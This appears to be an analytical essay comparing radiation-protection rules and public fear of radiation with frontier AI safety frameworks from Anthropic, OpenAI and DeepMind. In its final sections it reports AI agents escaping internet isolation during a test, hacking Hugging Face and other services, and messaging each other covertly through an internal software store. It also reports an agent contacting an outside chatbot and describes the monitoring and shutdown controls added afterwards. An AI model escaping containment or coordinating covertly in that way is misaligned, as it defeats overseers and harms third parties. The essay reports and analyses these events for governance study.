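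The NRC had a serious reason for wanting uniform rules. Carr feared that one state would release a site for any use while its neighbour sent equally contaminated soil to a licensed facility, and that nobody could work out how much money a company should set aside for cleanup. The policy left state powers to later rules but made clear that the agency preferred uniformity. Curtiss found it "incongruous" to call a risk too small to concern the NRC and still dictate how a state should handle it. The states also had the stronger case on fairness, because Congress had just made them responsible for the waste.

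LNT made the policy easier to attack, but it can't fully explain the opposition. By the NRC's figures, the lantern mantles that Carr mentioned would cause about four deaths a year, eight times as many as a practice at the new collective dose level, yet they hadn't provoked comparable opposition. Critics also needed a reason to calculate the deaths, and the prospect of an open-ended series of exemptions gave them one.

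LNT also created a legal difficulty. Geer argued that Congress had meant to exempt only waste that posed no possible threat to health, whereas the NRC promised "adequate" protection. Taken strictly, Geer's standard would allow no exemptions under LNT, because the model assigns some risk to every dose. The NRC could have avoided this problem by asserting a threshold below which radiation poses no risk, but it had no convincing evidence of one.

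It is harder to judge how much the name hurt the policy. Opponents had been mocking the idea as "linguistic detoxification" before July 1990, but their complaint was that the government would make waste safe by declaring it so, which they could have said under any name. The way the commissioners adopted the policy probably did more damage. They went ahead despite a warning from their own state-programs director and looked for a consensus only afterwards. By then some of the groups they needed wouldn't take part.

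Cochran also complained that the nuclear industry would get most of the benefit while future generations bore most of the burden. The NRC had already argued that the average citizen would gain from cheaper waste disposal and a stronger focus on larger risks. Those gains are real, but spread so thinly that a family living beside a landfill would hardly notice them. The agency also refused to consider whether a practice did society more good than harm, saying this was outside its expertise. Curtiss wanted it to keep the power to reject practices that did more harm than good.

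The exempted products fit Cochran's argument fairly well, since someone who buys a smoke detector gets both the radiation and the protection from fire. But people also had years to get used to these products, and none was introduced as part of a general policy. The record doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

### Floors that survived

Other countries have kept a negligible-risk floor. The IAEA's 1988 guidance, Safety Series No. 89, allowed regulators to exempt a practice that gave individuals about 0.01 mSv (1 mrem) a year and the whole population no more than about 1,000 person-mSv (100 person-rem). The European Union's 2013 directive on radiation protection uses the same individual dose for "clearance", the release of material from regulatory control. Regulators convert that dose into a concentration for each radioactive substance, so workers can measure a load of rubble before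 it leaves a nuclear site.

These levels are stricter than most of what the NRC proposed. Its main individual and collective levels were both ten times higher. But it had also chosen 0.01 mSv for consumer products and recycled materials, so a low number alone probably wouldn't have saved the policy. Clearance levels also have a narrower purpose. They determine when a particular load may leave a particular site, whereas the American policy covered land, waste and household goods.

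In 1997 the NRC adopted a dose limit two and a half times the main level that Congress had revoked five years before. Following a staff recommendation (NRC 1997), it allowed a former nuclear site to be released for any use if people there would receive no more than 0.25 mSv (25 mrem) a year. The EPA and the NRC argued over how clean such sites should be, but Congress didn't repeal the rule. The NRC had not described 0.25 mSv as negligible, and companies still had to reduce doses below it as far as was reasonable.

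American regulators of food and pesticides have also treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as insignificant. By the NRC's figures, the two individual dose levels in its 1990 policy carried 35 and 350 times that risk. Critics of the policy could therefore point to a stricter threshold already used elsewhere in the government.

Radiation specialists also became more cautious about the idea. Between 1993 and 2000, the Health Physics Society removed the terms "negligible individual dose" and *de minimis* (too small to matter) from its position statement on public exposure (Health Physics Society, 2024).

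### An echo in 2026

The old policy came up again on 10 August 2026, at the NRC's public meeting on the proposal to drop ALARA (as low as reasonably achievable). According to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), one of the more than 550 participants said that the new figure of 0.25 mSv a year for radioactive releases looked like the basis for a "below regulatory concern" level. David Garmon of the NRC "categorically" denied this. He said the figure was a threshold for reporting to the agency, and that companies would still have to monitor and record their releases "down to zero".

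The NRC slides for the meeting help explain the confusion, because they list 25 mrem both as a higher design objective and as the trigger for annual reports. Someone who heard only that could easily conclude that the NRC was becoming less concerned about smaller doses.

Garmon was right that the main difference is regulatory control. The 1990 policy would have let material leave the NRC's control, while the 2026 proposal would keep the releases regulated. But the participant also had a point, because both policies set a level below which a company no longer has to consider reducing the public's dose, and the new level is two and a half times the higher of the two 1990 levels.

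### Publishing a floor for AI risk

Most numerical proposals for AI concern how much risk is too much, but a regulator could also publish a level of risk too small to regulate. Suppose it exempted any model that added less than 1 in 100,000 per year to the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Curtiss's objection would apply, because a hundred such models could together add almost 1 in 1,000 per year, or about one expected death a year. The regulator would need a limit on the total, and someone would have to count the models.

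A floor for AI would also be harder to defend than the NRC's was, because AI developers have no formula like LNT for calculating risk. A company could measure the radioactivity of its scrap before selling it, but a model's risk can change after release when people connect it to new tools. However, a single American dispute over an industry that many people already distrusted is weak evidence of how the public would react to a floor for AI.

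A cutoff based on the computing power used in training is closer to a clearance level. Developers can measure that computing power, and a regulator can use the cutoff as a first filter without calling the exempt models' risk negligible. The cutoff may still exempt a dangerous model. To reduce that danger, a regulator could require developers to report serious incidents with exempt models too. It could also let states or other countries regulate those models. That would remove the best-documented grievance of 1990, but developers would then face the patchwork of rules that the NRC was trying to prevent.

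## How "no safe dose" affects public fear

People often sum up the linear no-threshold (LNT) model as "no safe dose", and some critics blame the model for much of the public's fear of radiation. Broughel (2024), in *Myths and Facts in Radiation Risks*, argues that cautious standards have contributed to "radiophobia". If that is right, the default causes a harm that estimates of shielding and paperwork costs leave out.

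### How "not proven safe" becomes "dangerous"

Nobody has shown a threshold below which radiation is harmless, but this doesn't prove that any dose is dangerous, because there could be a threshold that studies are too small to find.

In its position statement, the American Nuclear Society keeps close to the evidence and says that the risk below 100 mSv (10 rem) is uncertain, so radiation protection needs a model. But it is easy to forget that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is an assumption and to take "every dose carries some risk" for a finding. Many people understand "safe" to mean free of risk, so they take "some risk" to mean "not safe", and then "not safe" to mean "dangerous".

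Journalists differ in how strongly they state what LNT implies. Physics Today's *Experts publish dueling messages on low radiation doses* quotes a description of LNT as assuming that no dose is safe. Pappas wrote something similar but also gave the NRC's estimate of how large the risk is. The Wire's *Has Science Let Radiation Scare Us to Death* goes too far in saying that under the model all doses are dangerous, however small. A flight across the United States gives a passenger about 0.035 mSv (3.5 mrem), which under LNT adds a risk of about 1 in 570,000. Whether a risk of that size counts as dangerous is a value judgement that LNT doesn't settle.

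People seem to easily lose track of how large a risk is. *Exposure Knowledge and Risk Perception of RF EMF* cites research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, who found that non-experts pay less attention to how risk depends on exposure. *Perception of low dose radiation risks among radiation researchers in Korea* (Seong, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) states that some experts base their view of doses below 100 mSv on inconclusive evidence, and that their opinions have often added to the public's confusion.

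The way a risk is expressed also affects how much people fear it. Under LNT, a year at the full public dose limit adds a risk of 1 in 20,000, and 70 years at the limit adds 1 in 290. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much worse. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a pilot study in which people favoured seat belts more when they considered the 1 in 100 chance of dying over a lifetime of driving than when they considered the 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying on a single trip. In 1990, opponents of exempting small doses similarly multiplied tiny individual risks by the population.

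### Dread and unknown risk

Slovic's group began by asking people how risky 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to surgery, seemed to them. The participants in *Rating the Risks* were members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a group called the Active Club and a panel of experts. They ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with a score of 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the least risky one.

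The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts rated nuclear power much less risky than the other groups did, but they rated X-rays riskier.

The experts' scores closely followed each activity's annual deaths. Laypeople's scores followed them only moderately, and for nuclear power the difference came largely from what laypeople expected in a bad year. Almost 40% thought that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. A government study had estimated that the worst credible accident would promptly kill 3,300 people, and that the odds against it happening in the next year were about 2 million to one. The 3,300 figure leaves out later deaths from cancer, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement.

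The researchers then asked everyone to rate the same 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how well science understands it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern. "Dread risk" is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, probably fatal and instinctively frightening. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. People rated X-rays as more familiar, more voluntary and less catastrophic.

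Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the original 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the 30 items had hardly changed. Nuclear power had an average risk score of 64, second only to handguns at 77, while X-rays scored 20. Dread influenced the scores more than in 1978. The sample is too small to give the exact scores much weight, but the gap between nuclear power and X-rays is large and matches the earlier results.

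### Whether LNT causes the fear

LNT treats a millisievert of effective dose the same whether it comes from a reactor, a hospital or the ground, but people fear some sources much more than others. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently show that people see nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and radon as much lower ones. Yet radon gives the average American about 2 mSv (200 mrem) a year, twice what the law allows a member of the public to receive from a licensed operation. This uneven fear suggests that LNT is not the main reason people fear radiation.

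Opinion has also changed while the NRC has kept using the same model. According to *Communicating with stakeholders about nuclear power plant radiation* (2011), fewer Americans in 2008 than in 1991 believed that people living near nuclear plants receive harmful levels of radiation. The American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* reports that support for nuclear power rose from 33% in 2013 to 44% in 2024. Bisconti Research (2026) found 77% in favour of using it as one of the ways to provide electricity. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap between the two polls. Someone may support nuclear power because of climate change and still fear small doses, so polls on support are only indirect evidence about fear.

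In *Public’s Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, Dove and Clark describe an experiment by Parth Vaishnav and Ahmed Abdulla that measured the effect of the word "nuclear" itself. Over 1,200 Americans chose a mix of power sources for cutting carbon emissions. They all saw the same risk statistics, including deaths in the worst accident, but only half saw the names of the sources. Vaishnav and Abdulla estimated that dread led people to choose 40% less nuclear power. Better risk figures alone would therefore not remove the fear. But the experiment can't show whether the word made people think of bombs, Chernobyl, waste or the idea that no dose is safe.

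Nuclear weapons are a plausible rival explanation. Slovic and his co-authors suggested in 1980 that nuclear power's link with weapons might explain why people dread reactors and not X-rays. Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited* quotes the historian Spencer Weart as saying that much of the fear of reactors is "displaced fear of nuclear war", and that it naturally diminished when the Cold War ended.

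It is surprisingly unclear how nuclear accidents affect public opinion. Professor Pidgeon, quoted in the Science and Technology Committee's *Devil's bargain*, found it "genuinely puzzling" that support for nuclear power in Britain and the United States still matched opposition after the Fukushima accident. Breakthrough Journal's *The Public Confidence Game* claims that American support fell faster before the Three Mile Island accident than after it, and that petrol prices and the views of political elites have mattered more than accidents. The essay argues for looser radiation rules but predicts that this will have little effect on public confidence. If that is right, the existing rules can't have frightened people much, which is a problem for other critics of LNT who blame the rules for public fear.

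Some direct evidence links distrust to fear of radiation. *Social Perception of Natural Background Radiation and Its Implications*, a survey of 481 people, found that those who saw more risk in radiation tended to have less trust in institutions. But it surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether distrust makes people afraid or fear makes them distrustful. Similarly, fear could have led to LNT rather than resulted from it. Broughel himself writes that fears of radiation became "baked into" the scientific practices behind the standards.

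### Experiments with cautious messages

A direct test of the phrase "no safe dose" would give two groups the same facts about a small dose. One group would read that no dose is safe, and the other that nobody has found a threshold and that any risk is too small to detect. Experiments on mobile phones come fairly close to this design.

*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* reports an experiment in which 246 people in Austria each read one of eight texts about radio waves from phone masts. Some texts described a precautionary measure, and some added that scientists were unsure whether current protection was sufficient. The experiment found that precautions may make people more worried. A follow-up by Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006), *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, found the same, and also found that the precautions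 didn't increase people's trust in the authorities.

*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses* lists several more studies with the same result and calls that result fairly robust. It also cites an experiment in which people tended to become more worried after reading any brochure about the subject, even a purely technical one. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, which reports a later experiment in Germany and Greece, calls the overall findings mixed.

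Just hearing about a hazard might raise concern. Slovic and colleagues imagined an engineer who tries to reassure an audience by listing all the unlikely ways buried nuclear waste could escape. The audience might instead conclude that a lot can go wrong.

The phone experiments are also a better test of ALARA than of LNT. Participants read that someone was taking extra precautions, as a company does when it pushes doses below the legal limit, but not that every exposure carries some risk.

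Sahagún-Aguilar and Hurlbert (2026) tried to make Canadians less afraid of low-dose radiation. *Dynamics of Canadian perceptions of low-dose radiation following science-based educational communication sessions* cites surveys in Saskatchewan and Ontario in which over 70% of people saw even very small doses as dangerous. The researchers held sessions with 150 people, who looked at an infographic, watched a ten-minute recorded talk by a scientist and discussed it. In the sessions that compared small doses with everyday sources such as food, 40% to 67% of those who started out neutral, depending on the province, ended up with a favourable view. The study had no control group, and participants answered the second survey immediately afterwards, knowing that a university was behind the project. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

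On this evidence, LNT probably adds to the fear by supplying a frightening slogan, "no safe dose", but it can't be the main cause because it doesn't explain why people worry so much more about reactors than about X-rays.

### Fukushima, Chernobyl and refused scans

The most serious charge is that fear of radiation has killed people. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, claims that hundreds of people died prematurely or became seriously ill because of the evacuation around Fukushima in 2011, and blames the international system of radiation protection. Official figures are higher. Japanese authorities have certified more than 2,000 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima prefecture, mostly among elderly people. That count excludes people killed directly by the earthquake and tsunami.

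These deaths are hard to attribute to a single cause. The official category includes people who died after exhaustion, stress or a break in their medical care, and the earthquake and tsunami would have caused some of these problems without any nuclear accident. The authorities also ordered the first evacuations while the reactors were still failing and nobody knew how much radiation they would release. Fear of a very large dose was enough to justify leaving, whatever people believed about small doses. But moving hospital patients in a hurry, without proper care, was dangerous in itself.

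Caution about lower doses had more influence on how long people stayed away. The government mainly used an expected dose of 20 mSv (2 rem) in a year to decide which areas to keep empty. Under LNT, a year at that dose adds a cancer risk of about 1 in 1,000. A frail 85-year-old would probably die of something else before such a cancer could develop, so the move could easily be the greater danger. Someone who uses LNT properly can compare the two risks because the model gives a number for the radiation risk, but a person who believes that any dose is dangerous has no reason to compare them. Officials may also feel pressure not to make the comparison. *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified* describes an almost universal view that the authorities should reduce the risk from accidental releases to zero, which nobody expects of road traffic.

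In 2005, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of the affected countries concluded that damage to mental health was the largest public health problem caused by the Chernobyl accident. Exposed groups had about twice the anxiety of comparison groups and were three to four times as likely to report physical symptoms that doctors couldn't explain. But many of these people had also lost their homes, their government had at first concealed the accident, and the Soviet Union collapsed five years later. Studies can't easily separate the effect of fear from the effects of these events. Radioactive iodine also gave some children thyroid cancer, so parents had good reason to worry.

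Fear of small doses can also harm patients. Hurlbert, Shasko and Neetz (2022), in *Addressing Risk Perceptions of Low-Dose Radiation Exposure*, write that it leads some people to refuse diagnostic scans and treatment. A patient who refuses a useful 10 mSv (1 rem) scan avoids an added risk of about 1 in 2,000 under LNT, but may miss an illness that is far more likely to kill them. Hurlbert and colleagues add that the same fear makes LNT harder to revise, so the fear and the default may reinforce each other.

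### Whether "radiophobia" is a fair word

Lindberg accuses radiation protection specialists of letting radiophobia "reign unchecked". He admits that the word is a misnomer, because people's reactions to radiation don't meet the criteria for a clinical phobia, but he still finds it useful. The objection is that the word makes a disagreement sound like an illness and gives experts an excuse not to listen.

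The experts' record gives this objection some support. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that doctors had once irradiated enlarged tonsils, and that officials had let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range. Reviewers of the government's main study of reactor accidents were certain that it had understated its uncertainty. *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk* (Jackson and Kunreuther, 1981) reported that the NRC excluded core overheating from the accidents it used to evaluate plants, because it assumed that the emergency cooling would work. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. Experts had dismissed public worries about such accidents as irrational, which naturally made people suspicious.

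Dread isn't necessarily a mistake. A person can know how many people coal and nuclear power kill in an average year and still object more to a risk that somebody else imposes, or that could make a whole region uninhabitable. These are reasons to worry about large accidents, but not to believe that a dose equal to a day of natural background radiation is likely to give anyone cancer.

### Fear of AI

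Many people are uneasy about AI too. In 2025 a Pew Research Center survey found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. The question doesn't separate fear of losing a job from fear of human extinction.

It is also harder to say whether the public worries too much about AI. Slovic's group could compare people's fears with the number of deaths each technology caused, and found that experts' views closely matched those numbers. There is no such count for AI catastrophes, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three top concerns for the next five years, the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

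In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common criticism that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that messages about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide up, though it doesn't show whether research money or regulators' attention would shift. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that a message may cause some distraction if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present harms.

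Headlines about extinction warn of an enormous harm, whereas "no safe dose" means that even a tiny exposure is harmful. The equivalent claim about AI would be that every use of a capable model, or every small improvement in one, adds to the danger. Precautionary classification can be misread in a similar way. When a developer announces that it can't rule out that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, readers may conclude that the model can.

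Hoes and Gilardi's headlines don't test this. An experiment that did would give all participants the same test results for the same model. One group would read that the developer couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, a second that the developer had decided to treat the model as dangerous, and a third only which safeguards the developer had added. Researchers would then ask participants how likely they thought the model was to help an attacker and how much they trusted the developer.

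The phone experiments suggest that announcing a precaution could worry people more without increasing their trust. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar case from the 1970s, when leading genetic engineers drew attention to the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape, and quickly regretted it. People praised them at first for being responsible. But the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the public turned on the researchers.

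## Why radiation rules stayed strict while voluntary AI thresholds loosened

The NRC has kept its main dose limits since 1991. Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and in one of them it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, which many outsiders considered the most important commitment in the policy. OpenAI, however, tightened its rules in 2026 after its models broke out of a test environment, while the NRC was proposing to drop ALARA.

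### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, but left the safeguards for the higher thresholds largely undefined. Anthropic has since said it expected some of those safeguards to be more than any single company could achieve, and hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help.

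In October 2024 Anthropic loosened two of its testing commitments. It had promised to test its models every three months, with a safety margin for a sixfold increase in effective computing power. It extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with an informal estimate of future progress. The company said that constant testing left too little time to improve the tests, and that the science couldn't support a precise margin. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and hadn't designed some of them to provide the margin. But the same revision made the policy stricter in one way, by requiring Anthropic to argue that each model was far enough below a threshold instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

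On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic adopted it just before it had to meet the standard. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, later wrote that protecting against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

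Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, compare it with the earlier versions. The main changes to the pause commitment were these:

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready | If a rival was less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
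| 2024 and 2025 | Don't train or deploy the model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched |

The last row's commitments to delay apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Neither applies if a single leading rival is careless and Anthropic isn't clearly ahead.

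Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals did, but it withdrew promises about future models. For example, it now only recommends that the whole industry adopt security good enough to resist most state-backed thieves.

Anthropic also dropped its threshold for models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, which had become hard to apply. It made this change two weeks after deciding that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, and kept only the higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company now only recommends that developers make a strong argument of this kind at the higher threshold.

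In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must estimate the overall risk, including from some models it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding.

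Anthropic made three smaller updates by the end of May. One made explicit that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and another let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports. These updates didn't restore the old commitment, because Anthropic was free to pause but not required to.

### The reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason for loosening its thresholds was competition. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. It had once hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that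 the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

This uncertainty is enough to justify a precaution that one company can bear, but not enough to persuade its rivals or a government to stop. Karnofsky therefore expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would look like a false alarm and that some rivals would take advantage of it.

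Karnofsky also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive. If the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for years, so it was under great pressure to find that the model hadn't. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable decision because of this. But the incentive could help explain why Anthropic, when in doubt, treated Opus 4 as dangerous but didn't do the same for later models at higher thresholds. The safeguards for Opus 4 were nearly ready, while nobody knew how to build some of the safeguards required at the higher thresholds.

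Radiation protection has less of this problem. A company that measures a high dose usually has to add shielding or move a worker to another job, and it knows how to do both. If the only response were to close every reactor, the company's managers would have a strong reason to question the measurement.

Anthropic can be criticized for abandoning the commitment just as it was about to matter. Its leaders thought models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the necessary safeguards by then without something close to a pause. Some critics said that employees had repeatedly assured them the policy bound the company, and that people had chosen jobs partly on that basis. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding.

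The critics are right that the promise gave outsiders little protection. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so it does little if the company can withdraw it for that reason. Karnofsky's point that the policy allowed revisions confirms this. His better defence is that Anthropic would have revised the policy anyway when the time came, and that a late revision would have damaged trust more.

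Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and they point out that if Anthropic reports high risk, this will attract far less attention than a pause would have. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They object that the new transparency measures let Anthropic set its own goals and judge its own progress. They suggest inexpensive commitments that it could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its roadmap.

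Karnofsky expected ambitious but achievable goals to motivate people better than impossible ones. A little evidence supports this. One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was for the company to find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But meeting a goal isn't always impressive, since an earlier one, met by April, was only to launch some research projects.

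### Rivals in the other frameworks

OpenAI had already made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. The revision added a clause allowing OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

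The last condition provides little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards. Most of the protection then comes from the requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. A careless rival also makes the requirement easier to meet, because an attacker who can already get help from the rival's model gains less from OpenAI's.

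Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. But DeepMind also broadened its framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to some models it used only internally.

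Radiation rules have no equivalent of these clauses. A hospital can't exceed the dose limit because the hospital across the road does.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributed most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Agents that were meant to be isolated from each other used an internal software store to exchange messages and reach the internet.

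OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume only under new controls. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

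OpenAI also required much more monitoring. Automated detectors now had to check every step of some kinds of work by its most capable models and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If one of these systems reported that a model had probably crossed an important security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

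In a second breach, on 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

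In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company brought its new rules together. As the 日本時事新聞 article describes them, a model goes through three stages, and OpenAI must review both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments, with training cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
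| Internal use | In employees' everyday work, with access to company messages and code | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Release | By the public | The same training, filters and investigations of misuse |

A central system at OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system fails, the output of frontier models also stops. This is a cautious default because OpenAI treats a loss of control as a reason to halt, without waiting for evidence of harm.

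OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that nuclear and aviation companies write. That would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, just as LNT puts it on anyone who wants a looser dose limit. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

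Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. It had argued in a 186-page risk report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November, however, nine months after dropping its general commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause did not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted the industry to slow down.

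### Possible explanations

The most obvious difference is who can change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The NRC has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that can survive a court challenge. This explains why AI companies can revise their rules quickly, but not whether they make them looser or stricter. OpenAI, for example, used the same freedom to impose expensive new controls within weeks.

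Competition gives AI companies a reason to loosen their thresholds. A dose limit applies to every American reactor, so no operator falls behind another by obeying it. An AI company that adopts a stricter rule alone bears the whole burden and may lose customers to a rival. Competition didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing while Anthropic carried on, but it may have kept the pauses short and limited. OpenAI stopped only some of its work in August and resumed its most advanced training after 11 days in September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was actually stopping.

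The procedure for changing a rule may also matter. If Anthropic had been required to publish its rewrite in advance and answer objections, it would at least have had to defend dropping the pause commitment before doing so. Radiation rules show that such procedures can slow change but don't guarantee strictness. The NRC's procedures helped block a lower dose limit for workers. An executive order still pushed the agency to propose dropping ALARA, and so far the procedures have only delayed the final rule.

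Accidents are a plausible reason for OpenAI's change of direction. Axios reported that most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, and the July breach made one of them real. The timing supports this explanation, although the evidence about Astra arrived in the same weeks and would have justified some of the new controls on its own. But accidents can't be enough to cause such a change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also reached real organisations during tests, and Anthropic saw no need to pause in August.

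Some safeguard failures are also easier to detect than others. When a model escapes onto the internet, network records can show when and how, and engineers can fix the gap. If a limit on small radiation doses is too lax, the extra cancers can't be distinguished from the rest. Thresholds for biological weapons are in between, since a successful attack would be obvious but its absence doesn't show that a threshold is strict enough. This may be why OpenAI could improve its containment quickly while Anthropic's disputes about thresholds dragged on.

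The two kinds of rules also differ in who notices their burden. The burden of overly strict radiation rules is spread across many people and is hard to trace. An AI company directly notices the computing power and delays its safeguards require, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to other people, so it has a strong reason to weaken them. The July breach was different because some of the damage was to OpenAI's own systems, which gave the company a selfish reason to prevent another.

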